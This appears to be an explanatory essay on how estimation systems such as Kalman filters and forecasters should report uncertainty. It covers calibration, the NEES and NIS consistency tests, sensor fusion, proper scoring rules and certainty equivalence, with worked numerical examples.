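# Honest intervals or precise estimates: how systems should report uncertainty to those who act on it

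## What an estimator reports and what makes its uncertainty honest

An estimator is a procedure that turns imperfect measurements into a value for a quantity nobody can observe exactly, such as the position of an aircraft, the orbit of a satellite or next year's inflation. The result usually goes to someone or something that has to act on it. In an automated car, a tracker (the program that follows surrounding objects) sends the distance of a stationary van to a planner (the program that chooses the car's movements). The tracker could report "52 m" or "between 48 and 56 m". If the car needs 50 m to stop, the single number leaves 2 m to spare, so the car can wait a moment before braking. But the interval includes distances at which it is already too late to stop. If it is a 95% interval and the error is bell-shaped, there is about a one in six chance that the van is nearer than 50 m.

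The interval therefore seems more useful, provided the tracker's error really is about that large. But a tracker can just as easily output "between 51.5 and 52.5 m" when it is often wrong by 3 m, and the planner couldn't tell from the message. The two questions are therefore whether the recipient benefits from a statement of uncertainty at all, and what happens when that statement is wrong.

The term *downstream decision-maker* covers all recipients of an estimate, both machines and people. A controller, such as an autopilot, uses each estimate to compute its next command. A fusion system combines several estimates of the same quantity, typically weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so a source that understates its variance gets too much weight. For example, estimates of 52 m and 56 m, each with a variance of 4 m², combine to 54 m, but if the first source wrongly reports a variance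 of 0.25 m², the result is 52.2 m. Satellite operators decide whether to move a spacecraft when a close approach is predicted. Officials set policy using forecasts, some of which include their uncertainty. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) mentions the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report, which gives its forecasts as probability distributions.

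### Width, coverage and sharpness

A bare "52 m" is a point estimate, a single best value with no statement of its error. Most estimators in engineering also compute a covariance, their own estimate of the size and direction of their error. In one dimension the covariance is a variance, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same unit as the estimate. In two or three dimensions it is a matrix, which one can picture as an ellipse or ellipsoid around the estimate. A single camera measures a van's direction far better than its distance, so the ellipse is long along the line of sight and narrow across it.

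Converting a covariance to an interval requires an assumption about how errors are distributed. The usual one is the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, in which about 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation of zero and 95% within 1.96. A variance of 4 m² means a standard deviation of 2 m, so the 95% interval around an estimate of 52 m runs from 48 to 56 m after rounding. At 68% confidence, the same variance gives 50 to 54 m. The interval's width therefore depends on both the reported covariance and the chosen confidence level.

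Coverage tests the reported variance against the estimator's actual errors, which that arithmetic does not do. It is the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the reported interval. An estimator is calibrated, or honest, if its 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time, and overconfident if they are narrower than its real errors warrant. For example, if the real error variance is 4 m² but the estimator reports 0.25 m², its "95%" interval extends about 1 m either side of the estimate and contains the truth only 38% of the time.

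The usual measures of accuracy ignore the reported uncertainty. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026), a paper on how robots estimate their own movement, gives the example of a robot whose estimate is off by 2 cm at three consecutive scans. Its root mean square error is 2 cm whether it reports a variance of 4 cm², which fits the error, or 4 mm², which is a hundred times too small. A developer who looks only at the average error would rank the two reports as equal, but a planner that relies on the second cannot detect that the robot is lost.

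Calibration isn't enough, because an interval can be honest and still too wide to use. An interval of 0 to 200 m would contain the distance of nearly every van the tracker picks up. The planner also wants sharpness, meaning a narrow distribution or interval. Sharpness depends only on the report, not on whether the report is right. Gneiting and his co-authors showed the difference between calibration and sharpness in a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. At each step the computer drew a current state at random, then an outcome scattered around that state with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and issued the true distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and issued the long-run distribution of outcomes every time, like a meteorologist who always forecasts the seasonal average. Both were calibrated, with 90% intervals that contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes.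 But the ideal forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, while the climatological forecaster's averaged 4.65, about 40% wider.

In the same simulation, a third forecaster assigned each forecast at random to one of three students. One always aimed too high, one always aimed too low, and one had the centre right but the spread too wide. Every forecast was wrong, yet the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of the outcomes because the faults roughly cancelled over many cases. Coverage is an average, so a planner can learn little from it about any single interval. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as they can while staying calibrated, and statisticians have scores that reward the two together.

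### The Kalman filter in one dimension

A tracking filter reports a covariance with each estimate and also uses it to compute the next one. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and NASA used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. It repeats four steps, each of which takes a line of arithmetic in one dimension.

1. *Prediction.* The filter carries its last estimate forward with a model of the motion, which gives a predicted value $\hat{x}^-$. The model is imperfect, so the variance grows: $P^- = P + Q$ in the simplest case, where $Q$, the process noise, is the designer's figure for how far the object may stray from the model in one step.
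2. *Innovation.* A measurement $z$ arrives with variance $R$. The innovation is the difference between the measurement and the value the filter expected, $\nu = z - \hat{x}^-$. Both terms carry error, so the innovation should have variance $S = P^- + R$.
3. *Gain.* The gain $K = P^-/S$ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of the innovation to accept. As Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*, explain, a small gain keeps the estimate near the prediction and a large one moves it towards the measurement.
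4. *Update.* The new estimate is $\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\nu$, and its variance shrinks to $P = (1-K)P^-$.

Most working trackers insert a gate between the second step and the third. The gate discards measurements too far from what the filter expected, to keep out false echoes and faulty readings. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) analyses a gate that squares the innovation, divides the result by the innovation's predicted variance to get $\nu^2/S$, and accepts the measurement only if this ratio is below a threshold. For a one-dimensional measurement and a gate meant to accept 95% of valid readings, the threshold is 3.84, which is 1.96 squared.

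Suppose two filters predict a distance of 50 m and receive the same measurement of 55 m, with a measurement variance of 4 m². The first has an honest predicted variance of 4 m², and the second has an overconfident one of 0.25 m².

| | Honest filter | Overconfident filter |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance $P^-$ | 4 | 0.25 |
| Innovation variance $S$ | 8 | 4.25 |
| Gain $K$ | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| $\nu^2/S$ | 3.1 | 5.9 |
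| Gate at 3.84 | accepts | discards |
| Estimate afterwards | 52.5 m | 50 m |
| 95% interval afterwards | 49.7 to 55.3 m | 49.0 to 51.0 m |

The honest filter moves halfway to the measurement, to 52.5 m. The overconfident filter rejects the valid measurement and stays at 50 m, still reporting accuracy to within a metre. Even without the gate, its gain of 0.06 would have moved the estimate by only 30 cm. If the prediction errors actually have a variance of 4 m², the overconfident filter's gate discards about 15% of valid measurements, three times the share its designer intended.

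A badly chosen $Q$ alone can produce a variance like 0.25 m². With $Q$ at 2 m² and one measurement per step, the predicted variance of this filter settles at exactly 4 m². If a designer assumes that the object barely strays from the model and sets $Q$ at 0.015 m², the predicted variance settles at 0.25 m². But if the real motion still adds 2 m² of variance per step, the low gain lets errors build up faster than the measurements can correct them. The true variance of the predictions then climbs to almost 18 m², even with the gate switched off. A "sharper but overconfident" estimate is therefore a worse choice in a filter than in a one-off forecast, because the overconfidence also makes the filter less accurate.

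*Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) reproduces an older list of recommendations from NASA's navigators for spacecraft that must meet in orbit. The first is to maintain an accurate covariance, because the filter needs it to compute the right gain and to edit out unsuitable measurements.

### How engineers test a covariance

A single error can't show whether a reported variance is too small, since even an honest estimator is sometimes off by three standard deviations. The tests therefore pool many errors, each measured against the covariance reported for it. Two statistics do most of the work. The normalized estimation error squared, or NEES, uses the actual error $e$, the difference between the true state and the estimate. The normalized innovation squared, or NIS, uses the innovation, and it is the same quantity that the gate compares with its threshold:

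$$\mathrm{NEES} = e^{\top} P^{-1} e, \qquad \mathrm{NIS} = \nu^{\top} S^{-1} \nu.$$

In one dimension these reduce to $e^2/P$ and $\nu^2/S$. The robot with the 2 cm error has a NEES of 1 if it reports a variance of 4 cm² and 100 if it reports 4 mm².

When the filter's model is correct and the errors are Gaussian, the NEES and NIS each follow a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables. Its mean equals the number of variables in the sum. An honest filter's NEES therefore averages $d$, the number of quantities in the state, and its NIS averages $m$, the number of quantities in the measurement. In 95% of cases, the statistic is below 3.84 in one dimension, 5.99 in two and 7.81 in three.

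The NEES needs the true state, so *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) restricts its use to simulations and to trials with an external reference system. *Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. An engineer simulates $N$ independent true trajectories, generates noisy measurements from each, runs the filter on them and averages the NEES over the runs at each time step. If the filter's reported uncertainty is honest, $N$ times that average follows a chi-square distribution with $Nd$ degrees of freedom, which gives lower and upper limits for the average. With 50 runs of a one-dimensional filter, the average should lie between 0.65 and 1.43 at the 95% level. An average above this range means the filter is overconfident ("optimistic" in the engineering literature),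 and one below it means the filter is too cautious ("pessimistic"). The filter that reports 0.25 m² for a real variance of 4 m² would have an average NEES of 16.

*Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) tests a filter on a simulated epidemic modelled on Italy's third wave of COVID-19. The filter's NEES, summed over hospital cases, deaths and vaccinations, averaged 1.93. That is below the band of 2.59 to 3.44 expected of a calibrated filter, so the reported uncertainty was too wide overall. All of the excess width came from the vaccination figure. The filter was consistent, the engineers' word for calibrated, on hospital cases and deaths, which matter most to a controller that would set restrictions. A NEES summed over several quantities may not show which of them has the wrong width.

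Because real models never fit perfectly, Chen and colleagues settle for an estimate that is roughly unbiased, with a covariance at least as large as the true one but not very much larger. They deliberately err on the wide side. Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* that the NEES is also more sensitive to a covariance that is too small than to one that is too large. If a filter multiplies the right covariance by a factor $\rho$, the expected NEES becomes $d/\rho$. In one dimension, halving the variance raises it from 1 to 2, while doubling the variance lowers it only to 0.5.

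Once a system is in service, nobody knows the true state, so the NIS has to replace the NEES. Griebel and colleagues average the NIS over a sliding window of recent measurements so that an automated car can check its tracker while it drives. This check is useful but weaker than the NEES, because an error shared by the prediction and the measurement cancels out in their difference. Rønning and colleagues encountered this problem with laser scanners that locate a vehicle on a map the filter itself has built. Drift in the map shifts the prediction and the estimate together, so the innovation stays small.

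The two statistics can even give opposite results. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulates a system that tracks drones by their mobile-phone signals. The NIS averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, so an operator who saw only that statistic would have thought the filter too cautious. But the NEES averaged 23.29 against an expected 4, which means the reported covariance was about six times too small. Adjusting the measurement variance $R$ could not have fixed both, because both statistics fall as $R$ increases. The fault was in the filter's structure, and the paper advises against using such a covariance for gating or fusion downstream.

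Gating also makes the average NIS too low, even for a perfect filter, if the average includes only measurements that passed the gate, because the large values have been removed. By Or's formula, a one-dimensional filter with a 95% gate should average about 0.76 over its accepted measurements instead of 1. An engineer who doesn't know this will think the filter is too cautious and reduce the assumed noise. That tightens the gate, so the filter discards more valid measurements, and the remaining ones again look too good. This can start without any modelling error, as Or shows.

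A bad score also doesn't show what caused it. A one-dimensional filter that correctly reports a variance of 4 m² but has a constant bias of 2 m has an expected NEES of 2, the same as an unbiased filter that reports half its true variance. Yan and colleagues propose extra tests to tell the two apart, because the first filter needs a better model and the second needs a larger covariance. This matters in practice because filters in common use have been found to report covariances a hundred or more times too small.

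### Four positions

Engineers and statisticians have given four broad answers to what an estimator should report to decision-makers. The first is to report an honest interval, as wide as the real error, so that the recipient can weigh the consequences of a mistake. The second is to act on the best single estimate, because the recipient must choose one action and in some problems the interval's width would not change that choice. The third is to report when the Gaussian assumptions fail, because a covariance can look normal during and after an event the model never allowed for. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) shows this happening to a conventional satellite-tracking filter. The fourth is to report a guaranteed bound, a region that contains the truth with a stated probability under assumptions weaker than a full model of the errors.

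## The case for reporting an honest interval

Mistakes in opposite directions rarely do equal harm. A car that brakes two metres too early annoys its passengers, while one that brakes two metres too late may hit the van ahead. A planner should therefore lean towards the less harmful mistake, and how far it should lean depends on how wrong the estimate could be. The main argument for reporting an honest interval is that a point estimate omits this information, and the argument can be made exact.

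### Unequal costs and the best margin

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. A spacecraft operator has the same problem when loading propellant for a manoeuvre. Let $D$ be the amount the manoeuvre will need, which nobody knows exactly, and $a$ the amount loaded. Each kilogram too few costs $c_u$ and each kilogram too many costs $c_o$, so the expected cost is

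$$C(a) = c_o\,\mathbb{E}[(a-D)_+] + c_u\,\mathbb{E}[(D-a)_+],$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Now suppose the operator adds a little more. Let $F(a)$ be the probability that the need is at most $a$. The extra propellant goes to waste with probability $F(a)$, at a cost of $c_o$ per kilogram, and prevents a shortfall with probability $1-F(a)$, which saves $c_u$. The slope of the cost is therefore

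$$C'(a) = c_o F(a) - c_u\,(1-F(a)) = (c_u+c_o)\,(F(a)-q), \qquad q = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

The slope is negative when $F(a)$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the cost is lowest where $F(a) = q$. The best load is therefore the $q$-quantile of the forecast distribution, which the need stays below with probability $q$. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) proves this for any distribution of demand, and *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) calls $q$ the critical quantile.

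If a shortfall is 99 times as bad as a surplus of the same size, $q$ is 0.99 and the operator should load the 99th percentile of the need, which for a Gaussian distribution is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. For a mean need of 100 kg and a standard deviation of 10 kg, that is 123 kg. With a standard deviation of 2.5 kg, 106 kg is enough. The mean is 100 kg in both cases, so an operator who received only the mean could not choose between the two loads.

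The same formula gives the expected cost of acting on a wrong width. With costs of 99 to 1 and an honest standard deviation $\sigma$, the best load has an expected cost of $2.7\,c_o\sigma$. Ignoring the uncertainty and loading the mean raises this to $39.9\,c_o\sigma$, fifteen times as much. The expected cost is $18.0\,c_o\sigma$ if the operator trusts a standard deviation four times too small, and $9.3\,c_o\sigma$ if it is four times too large, so overconfidence here costs about twice as much as the same degree of overcaution. The width has no effect on the best load only when loading too much and loading too little are equally costly, because $q$ is then 0.5 and the best load is the median, which for a Gaussian forecast is the mean.

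Robot planners apply a related rule to collisions. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) study a planner that simulates many possible paths through a crowd and rejects any whose collision probability exceeds a set limit. It computes that probability from the reported uncertainty about the robot's position and the predicted positions of pedestrians. If those reports are overconfident, the actual collision probability can exceed the limit even when the calculated one does not. If they are much too wide, the planner rejects every path and the robot stops, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Serfling and colleagues note that several earlier studies of such planners found far fewer collisions than the limit allowed, so planners in this field often err on the side of caution.

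In self-driving cars, the reported covariance can directly determine where the car may go. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, built a planner that draws an ellipse around each predicted position of another car, large enough to contain that car's centre with a chosen probability. The planner enlarges the ellipse to account for the size of both vehicles and stays outside it. They ran the planner with two prediction models that share the same core. One also receives the perception system's uncertainty about each object's type, and it is better calibrated. In the scene they illustrate, the planner followed its lane smoothly with this model and swerved aggressively with the other. The comparison doesn't isolate calibration, because the better-calibrated model was also more accurate. Over three seconds, the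 best of its five sampled paths was off by 0.63 m on average, compared with 0.72 m for the other model.

### An honest estimator against a more accurate one

The harder choice is between an honest estimator and one that is more accurate but overconfident. Suppose estimator A has a true error of 3 m (one standard deviation) and reports 3 m, while estimator B has a true error of 2 m but reports 0.5 m. The recipient keeps a margin of three reported standard deviations on the dangerous side. The table also shows B when a recipient who knows it is overconfident multiplies its reported error by four. The last row instead uses the margin that would be best if the report were right, given the 99-to-1 costs from the propellant example. One metre of unneeded margin counts as one unit of cost.

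| | A | B as reported | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 3 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Error used by the recipient | 3 m | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Three-sigma margin | 9 m | 1.5 m | 6 m |
| Errors beyond that margin | 0.135% | 23% | 0.135% |
| Expected cost at 99 to 1 | 8.0 | 35.9 | 5.3 |

A recipient who takes the reports at face value is much safer with A. But one who knows that B understates its error fourfold should choose B, because a 6 m margin with B then protects as well as a 9 m margin with A. If a shortfall is less than about seven times as bad as a surplus, B is the better choice even without the correction, because its greater accuracy outweighs the margins it gets wrong. Above that ratio, the choice depends on whether B's overconfidence is known and stable.

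Someone has to compare B's estimates with the truth to find the factor of four, which is the square root of B's average NEES of 16. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives a parallel example from machine learning, in which an overconfident model rates its confidence in an image classifier's answers. It gives 90% for half of the images, on which the classifier is right 80% of the time, and 70% for the other half, on which the classifier is right 20% of the time. A user who wants 80% accuracy and trusts these ratings would accept every answer, since the average confidence is 80%, but would get only 50% accuracy. Only a user who has a set of images with known correct labels could learn to accept just the answers rated 90% and get 80% accuracy.

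The factor must also stay the same. If B's true error grows to 4 m in bad weather while it still reports 0.5 m, the rescaled margin of 6 m is too small 6.7% of the time, about 50 times the intended rate. Engineers have good reason to expect such changes. Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration*, prove that Kalman filters adapted to nonlinear measurements, which include most trackers that measure angles or distances, tend to understate their covariance. The understatement is worse when the sensor is more precise, because the reported error shrinks much faster than the real one. In some cases, a better sensor makes the estimate less accurate. An engineer who fits a correction factor and later upgrades the sensor would therefore need a new factor. Jiang and colleagues also note that engineers already inflate covariances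 in this way, and that the right factor takes extensive tuning for each problem. For one laser-based filter that Rønning and colleagues tested, the variance correction was about 400 times larger on difficult routes than on easy ones.

In two or more dimensions, even a stable factor may not be enough. Suppose a tracker reports an error of 0.5 m in every direction, but its real errors are 3 m along the line of sight and 1 m across it. Its NEES averages 40 instead of 2, so an engineer multiplies the variance by 20, which raises the reported error to 2.2 m in every direction. The NEES now averages 2, as it should. But the three-sigma margin of 6.7 m is too small along the line of sight 1.3% of the time, and more than twice as wide as necessary across it. Rønning and colleagues prove that, in general, multiplying a covariance by a constant can always correct its scale but never its shape, and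 that the average NEES doesn't measure the shape.

Rescaling the output also can't recover the accuracy that an overconfident filter loses through its low gain. Widening the interval around a drifting estimate makes the interval honest but doesn't make the estimate more accurate, so the correction has to be made in the filter's noise settings.

The best report in the table is B with its error stated as 2 m, so the comparison is not really an argument for A. It makes more sense for B's developers to correct the stated error once, before sending the report, than to leave the correction to recipients. The developers usually have simulations and reference data, which a planner or an operator usually lacks, and several recipients of the same estimate may each guess a different correction factor.

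### What one overconfident sensor does to a combined estimate

Suppose a radar and a camera measure the same distance with independent errors. The radar reports a variance of 1 m², but its true variance is 9 m². The camera honestly reports 4 m². A fusion system with the usual inverse-variance weights gives the radar 0.8 and the camera 0.2. The combined estimate has a true variance of

$$0.8^2 \times 9 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 5.9\ \text{m}^2,$$

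while the system reports $1/(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8$ m². The camera alone would have given 4 m². Adding a second sensor has made the estimate worse, and the system now reports a smaller variance than either sensor did.

The radar contains useful information. If it had reported a variance of 9 m², it would have received a weight of 0.31, and the combined variance would have been 2.8 m², lower than the camera's alone. When the radar reports a variance of 1 m², the combined estimate is better than the camera's only if the radar's true variance is below 6 m².

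Overcaution does much less damage here. If the radar reported 36 m², four times its true variance, its weight would fall to 0.1. The combined estimate would have a true variance of 3.3 m² and a reported variance of 3.6 m², which is still better than the camera alone. As long as the errors are independent, combining an honest sensor with an overcautious one can't make the estimate less accurate than the honest sensor alone, because at worst the overcautious sensor gets almost no weight.

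Even deliberately cautious fusion methods need honest inputs. They are usually cautious because two sensors may share an error of unknown size, for example when both rely on the same map. *Covariance intersection* chooses the weights so that the reported covariance is at least as large as the true one, whatever the correlation. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) sets out the condition for this guarantee: each input covariance must be at least as large as the true error covariance of that input. With a single distance to estimate, covariance intersection keeps the estimate with the smaller reported variance. In the example, it would keep the radar estimate, discard the camera's, and report 1 m² for an error variance of 9 m².

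### Scores that reward an honest report

A developer choosing between estimators needs one score that accounts for both accuracy and reported uncertainty, but a badly designed score can reward overconfidence. Some statisticians have ranked models by adding the squared error to the reported variance, which penalizes both inaccuracy and width. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a forecaster can always improve this score by reporting no uncertainty at all. For example, the robot from the first section, whose estimate is 2 cm off, scores 4 + 4 = 8 if it reports an honest variance of 4 cm², but a better (lower) 4.04 if it reports an overconfident 0.04 cm².

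*Proper scoring rules* remove that incentive. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace them to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Let $S(P, y)$ be the penalty for reporting the distribution $P$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $S(P, Q)$ be the expected penalty when outcomes actually follow $Q$. The rule is proper if

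$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. A forecaster who believes $Q$ then expects the lowest penalty from reporting $Q$, and under a strictly proper rule any other report has a higher expected penalty. The squared error by itself is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the mean of the report and gives no reason to state the right width.

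Three rules cover most uses in this field.

The *logarithmic score* is $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability density that the report gives to the actual outcome. For a one-dimensional Gaussian report with variance $P$ and an error $e$, it becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^2}{P} + \ln P + \ln 2\pi\right).$$

The first term is the NEES. The second grows with the reported variance, so it penalizes wide intervals. The score is in nats, and a difference of one nat means one report gave the outcome 2.7 times the density the other did. Rønning and colleagues score the robot this way. The honest report scores 2.1 nats per scan and the overconfident one 49, where lower is better. Cutting the variance a hundredfold lowers the score by 2.3 nats for sharpness but raises it by almost 50 because the reported variance no longer matches the error.

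The *energy score* measures distance instead of density. In one dimension it is

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent random draws from the reported distribution. Meteorologists know this version as the continuous ranked probability score. The first term is the average distance from the report to the truth, and the second corrects for the report's own spread. The score is in the unit of the measurement, and the robot gets 1.20 cm for the honest report and 1.89 cm for the overconfident one. The gap is small because the score approaches the plain absolute error, here 2 cm, as the reported variance goes to zero. Rønning and colleagues therefore prefer the logarithmic score for telling one very overconfident estimator from another.

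The *interval score* applies to reports that consist only of an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a claimed coverage of $1-\alpha$. The penalty is the width $u - l$ plus, if the truth lies outside the interval, $2/\alpha$ times its distance from the nearest end. For 95% intervals, $2/\alpha$ is 40. The robot's honest interval is 7.8 cm wide and contains the truth, so it scores 7.8 cm. The overconfident one is 0.8 cm wide but misses by 1.6 cm, so it scores 65 cm. As in the newsvendor problem, the best upper end balances two penalties. Raising it by 1 cm always adds 1 cm to the width, but reduces the penalty for missing by 40 cm if the truth lies above the new end. The best upper end is therefore the 97.5th percentile, which the truth exceeds one time in 40.

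Gneiting and Raftery used a penalty called the interval score to show that coverage and average width are not enough to rank forecasters. They simulated a process whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and issued 100,000 interval forecasts with each of three methods. All three had almost exactly 95% coverage. The standard method, which used the true spread at each step, had an average width of 4.00 and an average penalty of 9.55. The second method was designed to have the smallest average width with the right coverage. Its average width was 3.79, but its penalty was 10.64 because it shrank its interval to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. The third method ignored the current state and had the widest intervals, at 5.45, and the worst penalty, at 16.09.

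Different proper scores can rank the same two imperfect reports differently, as they do for estimators A and B. The table shows the expected penalties for both estimators when errors are Gaussian.

| | A | B as reported | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score (nats) | 2.5 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Energy score (m) | 1.69 | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| Interval score at 95% (m) | 14.0 | 34.1 | 9.4 |

All three scores rank the rescaled version of B first, as they must. The energy score also ranks the uncorrected B above A, while the other two put it far behind A. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data, so developers should choose a score that fits the application. For a planner that keeps three-sigma margins, the logarithmic and interval scores are better because they heavily penalize the large misses that cause collisions. The energy score suits a recipient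 who cares about typical distance from the truth.

### What calibration guarantees to a decision-maker

The people who build an estimator often don't know how harmful overestimates and underestimates will be for each recipient. One tracker may serve an emergency brake, a route planner and a driver's display, and the relative harm of the two errors differs for each. A developer who builds a safety margin into the estimate can suit only one of them, and the others may add their own margins on top. If the tracker reports an honest distribution instead, each recipient can use the quantile that suits it.

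*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that calibration gives when the forecast is the probability of a yes-or-no event. Both hold for every recipient who takes the action that looks best according to the forecast, whatever that recipient stands to lose. The first, "no surprises", is that the recipient's average loss is what they would have calculated from the forecasts. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of turning the forecasts into actions would have had a lower average loss.

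Suppose emergency braking carries a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 100, so a planner should brake whenever the collision probability is above 1%. A miscalibrated system reports a probability of 0.5% in situations where a collision actually follows 3% of the time, so the planner doesn't brake. The surprise is the gap between the predicted average loss of 0.5 and the actual average of 3. Braking every time would have meant a loss of 1, so the regret is 2 per case. If the system had reported 3%, the planner would have braked.

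Conversely, as Gopalan and colleagues recount, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that whenever a forecaster is miscalibrated, some recipient would do better by altering the forecasts before using them. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu later turned this into a measure of miscalibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes it as the most payoff a recipient could lose in any decision by trusting the forecaster.

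Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough to estimate the size of the loss if recipients may alter the forecasts in any way they like. The loss can be estimated if recipients may only stretch or squeeze the probabilities without changing their order. Anyone who hopes to correct an overconfident estimator from experience can therefore learn a simple rescaling from data, but not an arbitrary correction.

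For quantities such as distances, a weaker standard called quantile calibration requires the truth to fall below the reported 90th percentile 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) applies this standard to decisions whose loss only rises or only falls as the quantity increases, such as how close to stop to a van. If such a loss is never negative, it reaches ten times the average calculated from the forecast in at most 10% of cases. That average can still be wrong even when every percentile is met at the right rate, for example if the truth always lies in the upper half of the narrow forecasts and the lower half of the wide ones.

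Forecasts of many quantities at once are harder to calibrate fully, because checking every combination of predicted values would take far too much data. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a weaker standard called decision calibration. The forecaster names a set of loss functions, and a recipient with one of those losses must be able to calculate a decision rule's average loss from the forecasts alone. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) finds that a recipient who prepares for the worst case consistent with this guarantee can trust the forecasts as if they were fully calibrated.

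These guarantees all concern averages, but a planner decides about one van at a time. ICLR Blogposts illustrates this objection with a classifier that is right half the time and a model that gives every answer 50% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to recheck. Another calibrated model that gave half of the answers 80% and the other half 20% would be very useful. The second model has discrimination, the ability to separate likely errors from unlikely ones, which calibration alone doesn't provide.

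The same thing can happen with a tracker. Suppose its true error is 1 m in dry weather, three quarters of the time, and 3.6 m in rain, but it always reports 2 m. The average NEES is almost exactly 1, and the 95% intervals contain the truth 93% of the time, so few engineers would suspect a problem. But in rain, the error exceeds the three-sigma margin of 6 m almost 5% of the time.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) shows that quantile calibration limits how often losses far exceed predictions, even when the forecasts for individual cases are wrong. This limit applies over many cases, so it does not rule out an unexpectedly large loss in a particular condition, such as rain.

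The objection correctly shows that average coverage is too low a standard, but it doesn't favour leaving the uncertainty out. A tracker that reports only a distance gives the planner even less information about the rain, and one that always reports an uncertainty of 0.5 m is wrong in both kinds of weather. Developers should also check calibration separately in each condition they can recognize, and a strictly proper score gives them a reason to. The tracker that always reports 2 m has an expected logarithmic score of 2.11 nats, where lower is better. One with the same errors that reports 1 m in dry weather and 3.6 m in rain scores 1.74.

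## The case for acting on a single best estimate

Whatever an estimator reports, the recipient has to choose one action. A drone hovering above a marker in gusty wind needs a single command at each moment, such as "move half a metre to the left", and an interval for its position doesn't supply one. Supporters of acting on a single best estimate argue that in many problems the best command depends only on that estimate. They conclude that developers of such systems should work on making the estimate accurate, because the width of the reported interval won't change what the recipient does.

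### Why squared error makes the width irrelevant

The argument starts from a cost that treats errors in both directions alike and grows with the square of their size. Let $x$ be the unknown quantity, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ given everything the recipient knows, and let $a$ be the value the recipient acts on. Writing $a-x$ as $(a-\mu)+(\mu-x)$ and squaring gives

$$(a-x)^2 = (a-\mu)^2 + 2(a-\mu)(\mu-x) + (\mu-x)^2.$$

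The middle term averages zero, because $\mu-x$ does. The expected cost is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-x)^2] = (a-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The action appears only in the first term, which is zero when $a=\mu$. The variance adds the same amount to the expected loss of every action, so the recipient can't reduce it by choosing differently. The derivation doesn't require a Gaussian distribution.

Under squared-error loss, the overconfident estimator B from the previous section beats the honest estimator A. B's true error of 2 m gives an average loss of 4 m², while A's error of 3 m gives 9 m². B's false claim of 0.5 m accuracy doesn't enter the calculation.

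If the distribution is symmetric with one peak, its centre is the best choice for a single decision under any loss, quadratic or not, that depends only on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows.

### Certainty equivalence

Herbert Simon extended the result to sequences of decisions in 1956, while working on a Navy-funded project at the Carnegie Institute of Technology to develop planning rules for industry. The team's test case was a Pittsburgh paint factory, where each month the manager had to set production and the size of the workforce without knowing how much paint customers would order. Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* that a full probability distribution of future sales would have taken more data and computing power than a factory had. The team therefore approximated the factory's costs by a quadratic function, so that only expected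 sales would matter.

Simon proved that the best decision for the current month is then the one that would be best if future sales were certain to equal their expected values, a property called *certainty equivalence*. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) likewise showed that, under some conditions, a policy maker's best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity equalled its mean.

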